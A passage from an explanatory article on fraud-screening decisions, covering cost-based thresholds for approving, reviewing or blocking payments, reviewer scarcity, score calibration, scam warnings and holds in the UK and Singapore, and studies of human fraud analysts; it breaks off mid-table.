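Here **w** is the list of weights, *y* is FraudFox's estimate of the probability that the order was fraudulent, and *z* is 1 if it was fraudulent and 0 if not. Suppose FraudFox gave an order a 10% probability of fraud. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, the error *z* − *y* is 0.9, and the models that rated it as risky gain a lot of weight. If it turns out to be honest, the error is only −0.1 and the weights barely change. The Kalman gain, **K**, makes the adjustment larger for weights that are still uncertain.

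The remaining factor, *a*, controls how quickly the system discounts old outcomes. When *a* is 1, every outcome slightly reduces the uncertainty in the system's weights, so each new outcome changes them less, which is a disadvantage when fraudsters change tactics. When *a* is above 2, an outcome increases the uncertainty, which gives the latest evidence more influence. FraudFox sets *a* according to how long ago the customer placed the order.

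Butler and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two risk models. One was nearly perfect and the other nearly random, and they swapped roles partway through. With fixed weights, the errors stayed high after the swap. FraudFox recovered, and it recovered faster with forgetting. Butler and colleagues also report that fraud losses fell in the part of Amazon's system that uses FraudFox, but don't say by how much.

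#### The rule for passing an order

To derive the limit, Butler and colleagues simplify the real system to two options, passing an order or sending it to an investigator. The rule uses these quantities:

- *s* is the probability that the order is fraudulent.
- *v* is the price of the order.
- *m* is the profit margin, so an honest sale earns *vm*.
- *d* is the share of the price that the shop loses if it passes a fraudulent order. It is usually 1 − *m*, which is what the goods cost the shop.
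- *c* is the cost of an investigation.
- *f* is the cost of friction, such as a coupon for an honest customer whose order was investigated, or the purchases that customer no longer makes.

The shop's profit in each case is:

| | Honest order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | *vm* | −*vd* |
| Investigate | −*c* − *f* | −*c* |

Passing the order has an expected profit of (1 − *s*)*vm* − *svd*, and investigating it has an expected profit of −*c* − (1 − *s*)*f*. Passing is better when

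$$s < 1-\frac{vd-c}{v(m+d)+f}$$

For a $500 pair of shoes with a 10% margin, a 90% loss share, and $5 each for investigation and friction, the limit is 1 − 445/505, or about 11.9%. The shop should pass the order if the risk of fraud is below that. Under the same assumptions, the limit for a $50 order is 27.3%.

In the table, an honest order that goes to an investigator earns no profit, as if every investigation lost the sale. This makes sense if most customers cancel when the shop delays their order. But if the investigator clears the shoes and the shop sends them a day late, the shop still earns its $50 profit, less the $10 for investigation and friction. Including that profit lowers the limit from 11.9% to 2.2%, so many more orders are worth investigating.

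The difference is greatest for expensive orders. FraudFox's limit never falls below *m*/(*m* + *d*), which is 10% here, however high the price. With the profit included, the limit is 0.2% for a $5,000 order and keeps falling as the price rises. Butler and colleagues reject a simpler rule, based on the price times the risk, because it would flag nearly every expensive order for investigation. Including the profit brings that problem back. One way to reduce it is to let friction grow with the price. If one delayed customer in ten cancels, the average lost profit is $5 on a $500 order and $50 on a $5,000 order, and the limit for the $5,000 order rises to 1.2%.

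### Adding an automatic block

FraudFox's rule separates orders that the shop passes from those that people investigate. Many shops also refuse some orders automatically, which requires a second threshold. The illustration below makes one big simplification by assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. It uses FraudFox's symbols, but an honest order now earns its profit if a reviewer clears it. *F* is what refusing an honest customer costs the shop, on top of the lost profit on that order.

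| Action | Profit if honest | Profit if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | *vm* | −*vd* |
| Review | *vm* − *f* − *c* | −*c* |
| Block | −*F* | 0 |

Multiplying the honest column by 1 − *s* and the fraudulent column by *s* gives the expected profit of each action. Approving is better than reviewing when

$$s < \frac{f+c}{vd+f}$$

and blocking is better than reviewing when

$$s > 1-\frac{c}{vm-f+F}$$

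The review band lies between these two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this rule for medical decisions. If the probabilities are calibrated, reviewers make no errors and reviews are cheap enough, the cheapest policy is to decide automatically when the probability is low or high and send the cases in between to a person.

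If reviews are too expensive, the thresholds cross and the review band disappears. The shop then only has to choose between approving and blocking, and it should approve when

$$s < \frac{vm+F}{v(m+d)+F}$$

Keep the margin at 10%, the loss share at 90% and the cost of delay at $5, and suppose that refusing an honest customer costs the shop $50 in future business. The thresholds are then:

| Order | Cost of a review | Approve below | Block above |
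|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 | 0.022 | 0.947 |
| $500 | $45 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| $500 | $78 or more | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| $50 | $5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| $50 | $45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

For a $50 order, review is worthwhile only if it costs $22.50 or less. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even cost for a different method of identifying uncertain cases.

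Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band further. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile only if the automatic decision's chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewers' error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

### What happens when reviewers are scarce

A review can cost $45 even if it takes only $5 of a reviewer's time. If there is a queue, and reviewing the next order would have gained the shop $40, then choosing the first order also costs the shop that $40. To find the right value of *c*, the shop can replay last month's orders, raising *c* until the number of orders in the review band matches what its staff can handle.

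Approving a $500 order with a 60% risk of fraud has an expected loss of $250, and blocking it has an expected loss of $20. If a review costs $5, reviewing the order has an expected profit of $13, so the shop should have someone look at it. If a review costs $45, reviewing has an expected loss of $27, so an automatic block is better. Four in ten customers who place such orders are honest, and the higher review cost means they are refused instead of briefly delayed, even though the order and the model are the same.

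So a shortage of reviewers leads to more automatic blocking and more automatic approval, even when the model has not improved. When a review costs $45, $500 orders with a risk between 2.2% and 11% go through unchecked, and some of them are fraudulent. The range of risks sent to review narrows toward 18%, where approving and blocking are equally bad and a correct answer is worth the most. Without any reviewers, the shop would refuse every $500 order above 18%, including many that are about 80% likely to be honest.

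Merchants are under growing pressure to do without reviewers. The Merchant Risk Council (2026), an association of payment and fraud specialists, surveyed 1,278 people working for merchants in 37 countries. The share of merchants whose top fraud priority was minimising operating costs had tripled since 2024, to 29%, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity*.

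#### Thresholds that stay put

Many firms do not adjust their thresholds when staff leave, so payments pile up in the review queue. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, if no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. The money is hard to get back afterwards. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery procedure returned only about 9% of the value of the claims it accepted.

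The simulation compared two rules for choosing which transfers to review. The fixed rule automatically blocked the highest-scoring transfers and sent the next-highest to analysts, however busy the analysts were. The queue-aware rule left all blocking to analysts and required a higher score for review as the queue grew.

| | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' money lost, fixed rule | 12% | 32% |
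| Victims' money lost, queue-aware rule | 22% | 31% |
| Fixed rule's alerts that ran out of time | 2% | 77% |
| Queue-aware rule's alerts that ran out of time | 1% | 12% |

The fixed rule was clearly better with a full team but lost its advantage with half the team, because most of the payments it sent for review went through before anyone had looked at them. Honest customers had 127 payments wrongly refused in 20 days instead of 404, but only because analysts reached fewer cases. The staff shortage mainly harmed fraud victims. If a shop instead cancels every order its staff fail to review in time, the harm falls on honest customers, so deciding what happens to unreviewed payments matters as much as setting the thresholds.

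Changing when analysts work can also help. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulation, scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match the busy times of day, instead of spreading them evenly, cut the share of the fixed rule's alerts that ran out of time from 52% to 2%. These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute losses, because the simulation uses assumed values for the analysts' speed and accuracy and applies the same rule at every bank in the country.

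It also matters which analyst gets which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that an analyst who is better than all their colleagues at everything should still handle only the hardest cases, because the others can manage the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) developed a method for assigning cases at the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each case, then divides the work to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. They tested it on simulated teams of nine analysts.

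#### Payments too small to review

Better scheduling of reviews doesn't help when payments are much smaller than the cost of reviewing them. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied AI agents that buy online services and pay for them without asking a person each time. The median payment was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much. In their test, fraud detection cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at 10 cents per review, fraud detection would have cost more than the payments were worth.

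Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point at a median payment of about five cents, assuming each review costs $1. When the median is lower, they suggest having a person examine an agent's whole record once enough evidence has built up against it. The same idea works for customers who make many small purchases, since one review can cover dozens of payments.

### How the shop's own costs change the thresholds

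In the example above, a fraudulent order wipes out the profit on nine honest orders of the same size. For a software company with a 90% margin, the profit on one honest sale covers the loss from nine fraudulent ones. If the other costs stay the same, the company should approve $500 orders up to a risk of 18% and block only those above 99%. *How to evaluate a fraud provider*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, similarly contrasts software companies, which may accept some fraud to avoid losing sales, with luxury retailers, which may need stricter checks.

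Most shops choose from a few presets offered by their payment processor rather than calculating thresholds like this. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes three, from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue". When a shop switches between them, it sees an estimate, based on its last four months of data, of how much fraud the new setting would block and how many payments it would accept. The processor Adyen offers four thresholds for one model. Its *How can I find the balance between conversion and fraud prevention?* recommends the strictest for businesses where one fraudulent payment wipes out the gain from many genuine sales.

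Adyen also recommends the strictest setting for shops that are about to enter a card network's monitoring programme, which covers shops with too much fraud or too many disputes. The formulas above give each fraudulent order a fixed cost, so they leave out the much higher cost of the order that pushes a shop over the network's limit.

Liability rules can change *d*. A shop is normally responsible for the payments it accepts, including fraudulent ones, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. But if the customer's bank confirms the payment through 3D Secure, an identity check during checkout, responsibility for fraud typically moves to the bank. With *d* at zero, the approval threshold in the illustration rises above 1, so the shop would do best to approve every such order, however suspicious. Fraud can still happen, but the bank, rather than the shop, now has the financial incentive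 to stop it.

Other firms' decisions affect *d* even when liability stays the same. The card issuer may decline an order that the shop has approved, and the shop then earns and loses nothing. If issuers decline half of the fraud that a shop approves but few honest payments, the shop's expected loss on a risky order falls by about half. In *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, Nanduri, Jia and colleagues criticise conventional decision methods for ignoring what banks and manual reviewers do next.

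### Costs that the firm does not bear

All these calculations minimise the firm's costs. The $50 for refusing an honest customer is the business that the shop expects to lose. It does not include the customer's missed flight or the hour they spend on the phone to their bank.

Suppose refusing an honest customer costs that customer $200, which the shop doesn't bear. If the shop counted this loss, *F* would be $250, and with $45 reviews it would block $500 orders above a risk of 85% instead of 53%. At risks between 53% and 85%, an automatic block saves the shop money but costs the shop and its honest customers more in total than a review would. *F* understates the total harm most when customers have nowhere else to go, because the firm doesn't lose their business even if the harm to them is large. This is a much more serious problem when a bank freezes the account someone's wages go into than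 when a shop refuses to sell them a pair of shoes.

The same blind spot can make a firm too lenient. Suppose a bank earns nothing on a $500 transfer and bears only 15% of any fraud loss, in line with the European figures for 2024. A review costs it $5, and delaying a genuine payment costs it another $5. The bank would save money by reviewing only transfers with a fraud risk above 12.5%. If it bore the whole loss, that threshold would fall to about 2%. The bank therefore loses money by checking transfers between those two levels, even though the checks are worthwhile for customers.

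A firm can correct for this by including the customer's losses in the formula alongside its own. Its estimates of them will be rough, but leaving them out treats them as zero. Zeimarani and colleagues, for example, assumed that a wrongly blocked transfer does harm worth 50 Brazilian reais plus 2% of the amount. In their main tests, the rules ranked the same when the researchers halved this figure and when they multiplied it by ten, because the score was accurate and led to few wrongful blocks. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough.

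### When the score is wrong

The formulas treat *s* as a true probability, so they give the wrong answer if extra weight on fraud in training has inflated the scores, as in Sharma's tests. In that model, a score of 0.95 would mean a fraud probability of about 2.4%. With $5 reviews, a shop that treated the score as a probability would automatically block a $500 order at 0.95, even though about 98% of such orders would be legitimate. The correct action would be a review, though the order would only narrowly qualify for one.

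Researchers rarely check for this. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 71 experimental studies of a popular technique that adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data, and none of them reported any measure of calibration. The review concludes that moving the threshold achieves the same balance between the two kinds of error without changing the probabilities.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage on five public datasets, none of them about payment fraud. Discarding common cases until both classes were the same size raised the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 5 percentage points to 19. The quality of the ranking hardly changed, so a firm that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. Adding artificial examples did much less harm, and recalibrating the scores afterwards more than reversed the damage. But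 *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites other work in which recalibration sometimes failed, so a firm should check the corrected scores against recent payments before using them in a formula.

Scores can also become unreliable at the top of the range, where automatic blocks happen. Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to their score to test the rules with a worse model. At the highest noise level, a huge number of transfers had the maximum score, and the fixed rule blocked them all. It wrongly refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers in 20 days, compared with about 400 when the score was good. Fraud and wrongful blocks together cost nearly eight times all the money at risk from fraud, so approving every transfer would have cost far less. A cap on the number of automatic blocks per hour would limit this kind of failure.

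The score must also predict the event that causes the cost. Stripe produces one score for the chance that a card payment is fraudulent and another for the chance that it leads to a fraud dispute. The two can differ because some issuers deal with stolen cards internally and never report the fraud to the card network. A shop needs the dispute score to estimate its own losses from disputes and the fraud score to estimate the harm to cardholders.

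### Fraudsters who learn the threshold

Fraudsters can adapt to a fixed threshold, just as they can to a fixed rule. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudulent orders cluster just below the threshold for investigation. An order in that range may therefore be much riskier than its score suggests, even if the score was well calibrated a month earlier. The shop approves these orders without a check, so this is where it has the least protection.

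FraudFox responds by letting outcomes near the line change its weights the most. Once Amazon learns that an order was fraudulent, that order affects the weights exponentially less the further it was from the line. A cluster of fraud just below the line quickly changes the scores, so that similar orders land above it. Label delay limits how fast this can work.

Stripe can respond more quickly but less precisely. When its models detect an attack on a shop, they lower the blocking threshold until the attack seems to be over. Meanwhile, Stripe may block an honest customer's payment that would have gone through the day before. Lowering the threshold makes sense if the attack has raised the real probability of fraud at each score, but if the alarm is false, it only adds false declines.

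## Identity checks, warnings and holds

When a score is too high to approve and too low to refuse, asking the customer usually costs less than asking an analyst. The customer also knows things that the bank doesn't, such as whether they have just ordered a laptop. In many systems, therefore, the human in the loop is the person making the payment. This generally works better against strangers than against scams:

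| Action | Against a stranger with stolen details | Against a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up check | Strong, unless the thief also has the phone or passcode | Weak, because the real customer passes |
| "Was this you?" message | Strong, if it reaches the real customer | Weak, because the truthful answer is yes |
| Tailored scam warning | Weak, because the thief ignores it | Useful, depending heavily on the design |
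| Call from the bank | Strong, if the bank has the right number | Promising, but nobody has measured it well |
| Timed hold | Gives the real customer time to notice | Better against hurried scams than long ones |

### Proof of identity

A step-up check requires something a thief is unlikely to have, such as the customer's face, phone or physical card. Customers who fail can usually try again or use another method before the system refuses the payment.

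Suppose a bank sends 1,000 risky transfers to a step-up check. Strangers are making 100 of them, deceived customers are making another 100, and the other 800 are legitimate. If the check stops 95% of the strangers and 3% of the real customers, then 5 strangers, 97 deceived customers and 776 legitimate payers get through. Among the transfers that pass, the risk that a stranger is paying has fallen from 10% to 0.6%, but the risk of a scam has risen from 10% to 11%. A bank that lowers its overall fraud score after a passed check will therefore let scams through. It needs to estimate the two risks separately and lower only the risk that a stranger is paying.

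Identity checks help less against scams in which the victim makes the payment. In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Cavaglieri, in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, reports that fraudsters are also increasingly persuading British victims to approve card payments, now that banks have tightened their controls on transfers.

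A simpler check is a "was this you?" message, which the bank sends to the customer's phone with the details of a payment to ask whether they made it. If they answer no, the bank can refuse the payment and cancel the card. If they answer yes, it lets the payment through or invites them to try again. A scam victim may truthfully answer yes, according to a column in The Paypers.

The wording of an approval request can help if the criminal has lied about what the customer is approving. In some Singaporean phishing cases, victims gave a one-time code to a fake courier, supposedly to pay a small redelivery fee, and the criminals then added the victims' cards to a phone wallet. A message reading "Add your card to a new phone?" might have exposed the lie, which a bare code or an "Approve" button would not have done.

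### Errors that the customer can fix

Identity checks also stop honest people. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) examines why this happens with a step-up check in which customers scan a bank card with their phone's camera to prove that they have it. An earlier system, Boxer, ran on 3.5 million phones between July 2019 and November 2020. It read the card number for 89% of iPhone users but only 47% of Android users.

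The main problem was slow phones. On Android phones that processed less than one camera image per second, Boxer succeeded for only 32% of users. These phones made up 45% of the Android devices but only 4% of all devices in the study. A company could therefore recover most of the customers its app had wrongly flagged and hardly notice that it was shutting out people with cheap phones.

Din and colleagues designed a replacement, Daredevil, which cut the number of phones running at such slow speeds by a factor of about ten. It scans both sides of the card and checks for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a computer screen or a logo that doesn't match the card number. It also combines the results from several images, so one blurred image is less likely to decide the outcome. In a test on real cards, Daredevil wrongly flagged 7 of 310 scans, or 2.3%, and most of these errors cleared on a further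 scan.

Phones and image models have improved since 2021, but the test is still a good example of a recoverable error. The customer could correct it within seconds, while the payment was waiting, without having to persuade anyone. But a customer whose phone is too slow will probably fail again, and needs a different check, such as a code from the bank or a phone call. Firms also have to limit the number of attempts, because thieves can retry too.

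### Scam warnings

A tailored warning describes the scam that the payment resembles. Someone paying a new landlord might see a message about fake rental listings and then choose whether to continue. The bank needs to know what the payment is for to tailor the warning, so it often asks the customer.

The best evidence comes from an online experiment in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023). The 8,958 UK adults who completed it each handled three payments in a simulated banking app: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and a tax bill. One of the three was a scam, with clues that gave it away. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the app and rewarded them for making the genuine payments and avoiding the scam.

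| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings like those banks already used | 22% | 57% |
| The same, plus buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank | 10% | 43% |
| The same, plus the buttons and messages about losing money | 8% | About 37% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No clear change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

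With ordinary warnings, more than one in five participants still paid the scammer. Adding messages about losing money, without the buttons, lowered this only to about 18%. The messages had no effect on the tax scam, perhaps because participants feared the tax office more than losing money. The messages also stopped working by the third payment, but the buttons kept working. They gave people an easy way to back out when they had doubts, and to delay a decision that the scammer wanted them to rush.

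Under the best version, participants still abandoned half of their genuine payments, compared with 43% under ordinary warnings. Akesson and colleagues consider the effect on genuine payments an upper bound, because they had told participants that some requests might be fraudulent. But telling them this probably also made the scams easier to spot. No criminal had spent weeks winning the participants' trust either, so a romance scam victim would be much harder to stop than the 4% suggests.

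The experiment also contained far more fraud than real payments do. Suppose a bank uses the best version on 1,000 payments, of which 100 are scams. If the effects were the same as in the experiment, the bank would stop 18 more scams than with ordinary warnings and lose 63 more genuine payments, or 3.5 for each extra scam stopped. This may well be worthwhile, because a customer can usually make a genuine payment the next day, whereas most scam money is lost. But if only one payment in 1,000 is a scam, the bank would lose nearly 400 genuine payments for each extra scam stopped. So the bank needs a reasonably good fraud score to decide who sees the warning.

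Some customers are also easier to deter than others. Participants aged 65 or over were 3 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to make the scam payment, but 23 points less likely to complete a genuine one. A bank that counts only the scams it stops would miss the genuine payments that older customers don't complete.

In two months, National Australia Bank customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after receiving the bank's scam alerts, according to Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments*. Some of these payments may have been genuine, so the figure does not measure how much fraud the alerts prevented. In a survey by the fraud-prevention firm Tunic Pay and the pollster Opinium, reported by The Paypers, only 33% of UK adults said they read fraud warnings before paying.

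Some banks ask the customer a question and act on the answer, instead of relying on the customer to read a warning. Santander UK asks customers buying something on Facebook Marketplace whether they have seen the item in person, and stops the transfer if they say no, according to BioCatch, a fraud-detection firm. This can stop a buyer who has only exchanged a few messages with the seller. A criminal can get round the check by coaching the victim to say yes.

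Warnings can also save a bank money, because it may be able to refuse a refund to a customer who ignored one. This gives banks a reason to show warnings whether or not they work. *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, by the consumer group Which?, found that British banks were using ignored warnings as a reason to refuse refunds under a voluntary code introduced in 2019. Refunds have since become mandatory in many cases, but banks can still reject a claim if the customer was not careful enough. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, found that banks rejected 3% of eligible types of claim for this reason, and that one firm rejected more than 25%.

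### Calls from the bank

While the payment is on hold, a member of staff calls the customer on the number on file and asks questions that don't fit on a warning screen, such as how they met the payee, what the money is for and whether anyone has told them to keep it secret. If a stranger made the payment, the call usually reveals this at once. If the customer is being scammed, their answers may sound rehearsed or match a story the staff member recognises from other cases. Uri Rivner of Refine Intelligence, a company that helps banks analyse such conversations, compares the call in The Paypers to having the key witness testify.

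British payment firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to "break the spell". This is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews with the firms, not from comparing similar customers who did and did not receive a call. Frontier Economics also estimated that scam losses on domestic transfers fell by £73 million a year after refunds became mandatory. But firms also improved their monitoring, warnings and payment limits during that time, so the share of the fall due to calls is unknown. The fall also depends on how scams are counted. UK Finance, which counts them by the date the bank closed the case rather than the date of the payment, reported that scams rose 19% in 2025.

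Singapore's police report that their Anti-Scam Centre and its partners prevented at least S$127.1 million of losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with victims at various stages of a scam. That figure depends on an assumption about how much the victims would otherwise have paid.

Criminals also pretend to be the bank. In 94% of Singapore's cases involving fake government officials, callers posed first as staff from banks, telecoms companies or other financial firms, and then as local officials. A customer who distrusts such calls may hang up on the real bank. Singapore's major retail banks have therefore begun sending an app notification at the start of a genuine call, so customers can check who is calling.

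### Timed holds

If a stranger has taken over the account, a hold gives the owner time to notice. If the customer is being scammed, it gives them time to talk to a relative or look up the supposed investment firm, and it stops the criminal from rushing the payment through. A one-day hold is unlikely to be enough for someone who has been sending money to an online partner for months.

Britain and Singapore have introduced three quite different restrictions:

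| | UK delay power | Singapore banks' 24-hour hold | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | October 2025 | July 2025 |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer | More than half the balance leaves an account of at least S$50,000 within 24 hours | Reasonable belief that the person will give money to a scammer, and that they need the order's protection |
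| Who decides | The paying bank | The bank, using a fixed threshold | A police officer |
| Time limit | End of the fourth business day after the order arrives | 24 hours, though the bank may reject the payment instead | 30 days, with up to five extensions |

#### The UK power

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets banks delay suspicious sterling transfers within the UK. The bank must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the payment order. By the same deadline, it must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do. It must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, such as a late-payment fee, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment.

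HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, describes banks' power to hold a payment as an additional 72 hours, but weekends can make the wait much longer. If a customer orders a transfer on a Thursday, the bank can hold it until the end of the following Wednesday.

A high fraud score may not be enough to justify this. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual basis and warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Under the cost formulas, a large transfer with a 1% risk of fraud could be worth a phone call, but that risk alone seems unlikely to amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion. The bank would have to make the call within the ordinary time limit.

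The bank may use the extra time only to make enquiries, such as contacting the customer, the police or the receiving bank, and must send the money as soon as it is satisfied. It can try to talk the customer out of paying, but it can't hold every suspicious payment for four days in the hope that the customer will reconsider. The Financial Conduct Authority also says that banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, so an automated message is unlikely to be enough.

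Payment firms feared unintended consequences when the power to delay payments came in, according to Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024). There is little public evidence on whether they were right. The Treasury said in June 2026 that it does not collect data on the power, and Frontier Economics left it out of the 2026 evaluation. The regulator expects banks to record the grounds, length and outcome of each delay, so they should be able to work out how many delayed payments were genuine.

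#### Singapore's 24-hour hold

Singapore's banks hold some payments for 24 hours. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) calls the hold a "cognitive break". During the hold, the customer can cancel the payment, or verify it through a branch, cash machine or call centre, depending on the bank, to have it released sooner. Otherwise the bank releases it automatically after 24 hours. Standing orders and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt.

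If a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$15,000 in the afternoon, the second transfer takes the total above half and triggers the safeguard. The bank then holds or rejects that transfer and every later one from the account. But a criminal could tell the same customer to send exactly half, S$40,000, which wouldn't trigger the safeguard. The remaining S$40,000 would then be below the minimum balance for protection. Cash withdrawals don't trigger the safeguard either. The banks' other fraud checks might catch such payments.

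The hold also catches people moving savings to their own accounts at other banks. When customers complained, the banks' association and the regulator replied that one bank cannot verify who owns an account at another, according to Fintech News Singapore.

#### Singapore's restriction orders

The Protection from Scams Act 2025 goes much further by letting a police officer order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash-machine withdrawals and credit if other attempts to convince the person that they are being scammed have failed (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The order goes to seven major banks by default and can last up to 180 days, including extensions. While it is in force, the person must apply to the police for money to live on.

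The police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Two ended because they had reached the maximum number of extensions, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed. These numbers suggest that the police do treat the orders as a last resort, and that six months is not always long enough to change a victim's mind.

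### When the customer insists

The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that Singapore's government, in arguing for the Act, cited a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. Supporters of intervention can argue that stopping such a payment respects the victim's wishes, because she meant to help a partner and would presumably have kept her money had she known the recipient was a criminal.

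The objection is that the bank or the police may be wrong, and that adults are entitled to make foolish decisions with their own money, such as lending to an unreliable friend or putting their savings into a risky but genuine investment. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) called the planned police powers intrusive, though it also described the worsening scams that had prompted them.

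If three other victims have reported the receiving account, the bank has good reason to refuse the payment, because the customer is probably mistaken about a fact. If the bank knows only that the payment is large and the payee is new, refusing it replaces the customer's judgment with a guess. A short hold is easier to defend in that case, because the customer still makes the final decision and a mistaken hold usually delays the payment by a day or so.

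Refusing a payment may also achieve little. Respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation pointed out that a customer who still trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank. Singapore's orders largely prevent this by covering several banks at once, but the person then needs police permission to spend their own money. The banks said that less drastic restrictions, such as a cap on transfers that leaves regular bills alone, would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make these restrictions a priority.

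The appeal process is another weakness. A person under an order can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal. Someone outside the police would be better placed to decide whether the officer had enough evidence, especially before a fourth or fifth extension.

Public support for brief payment delays does not necessarily extend to long restrictions. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, 83% of UK adults said they would accept slight delays to keep their payments secure. In the Tunic Pay survey, 75% of respondents thought delays of up to 72 hours were ineffective against fraud.

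Bank customers in Singapore can't opt out of the 24-hour hold, according to OCBC bank's web page *Shared Responsibility Framework*. An instant opt-out wouldn't protect victims, because scammers would tell them to use it. But a bank could let customers switch off the hold with a week's notice. People who regularly move large sums could then do so without the hold, and the option wouldn't help a scammer who needed the money that afternoon.

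## What human reviewers add

Payments in the review band go to fraud analysts. The average online merchant screened 21% of its orders by hand in late 2025, down from 25% in 2024, according to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). Fifty-two percent of merchants expect to spend the same or less on fraud staff over the next two years. The protection customers lose as a result depends on how often analysts correctly judge cases the model would have got wrong, and few researchers have tested this with real analysts.

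### The analyst's job

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large, unnamed online retailer reviews orders. The retailer's model gives each order a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500, which make up 82.1% of orders, and refuses those above 617, which make up 3.2%. The remaining 15% or so go to analysts, along with some orders that the retailer's own rules pick out regardless of score. Only about 15% of the orders scoring between 500 and 617 are fraudulent.

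The analyst sees the fraud score on the same screen as the items ordered, the billing and delivery addresses, the location suggested by the internet address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or customer account. The analyst can approve the order, refuse it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer.

Suppose a customer from Leeds orders a $900 camera for delivery to a hotel in Lisbon, using a card with two years of ordinary purchases and a device the retailer has never seen. The buyer could be a thief, or a tourist whose bag was stolen. The analyst can't tell which from the screen, but a phone call would probably settle it. The analyst usually has about a minute to decide whether the order is worth a call, because the retailer cares about speed as well as correct decisions.

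Other reviews take longer. At JD.com, experts needed about 15 minutes per case before the company gave them a language model to draft the analysis. Zeimarani and colleagues found no public figure for how long reviews of instant transfers take in Brazil.

### What a person can find out

An analyst who reads the same fields as the model and looks for the same warning signs will mostly reach the same conclusion, but more slowly. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect this happens at the retailer, because showing analysts the model's score made them faster without clearly reducing the cost of their mistakes.

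People are more useful when they can get information that the model doesn't have. The customer can explain the hotel address, or say that they never ordered a camera. An analyst may know that Lisbon is hosting a football final this weekend, which would explain a sudden rise in orders to hotels. The model can't learn this from its labels until weeks later. A person can also notice a wrong input, such as a customer's internet address that the software has placed in the wrong country.

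This suggests checking whether a review team's analysts can contact anyone or look anything up. If they can do neither, they are only giving a second opinion on the evidence the model used.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

The fraud-detection firm Feedzai has tested analysts twice, using past orders from this retailer. The same three professionals, all already familiar with the review system, took part both times. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave them 1,300 orders, half of them fraudulent, which they could only approve or refuse. Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Feedzai and Carnegie Mellon University, repeated the experiment with larger samples and the real fraud rate of 15%, and also let the analysts escalate orders.

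In both experiments, the analysts first worked from the order data alone. They then saw the fraud score as well, and finally the score with an explanation.

| | 2021, data only | 2021, with score | 2022, data only | 2022, with score |
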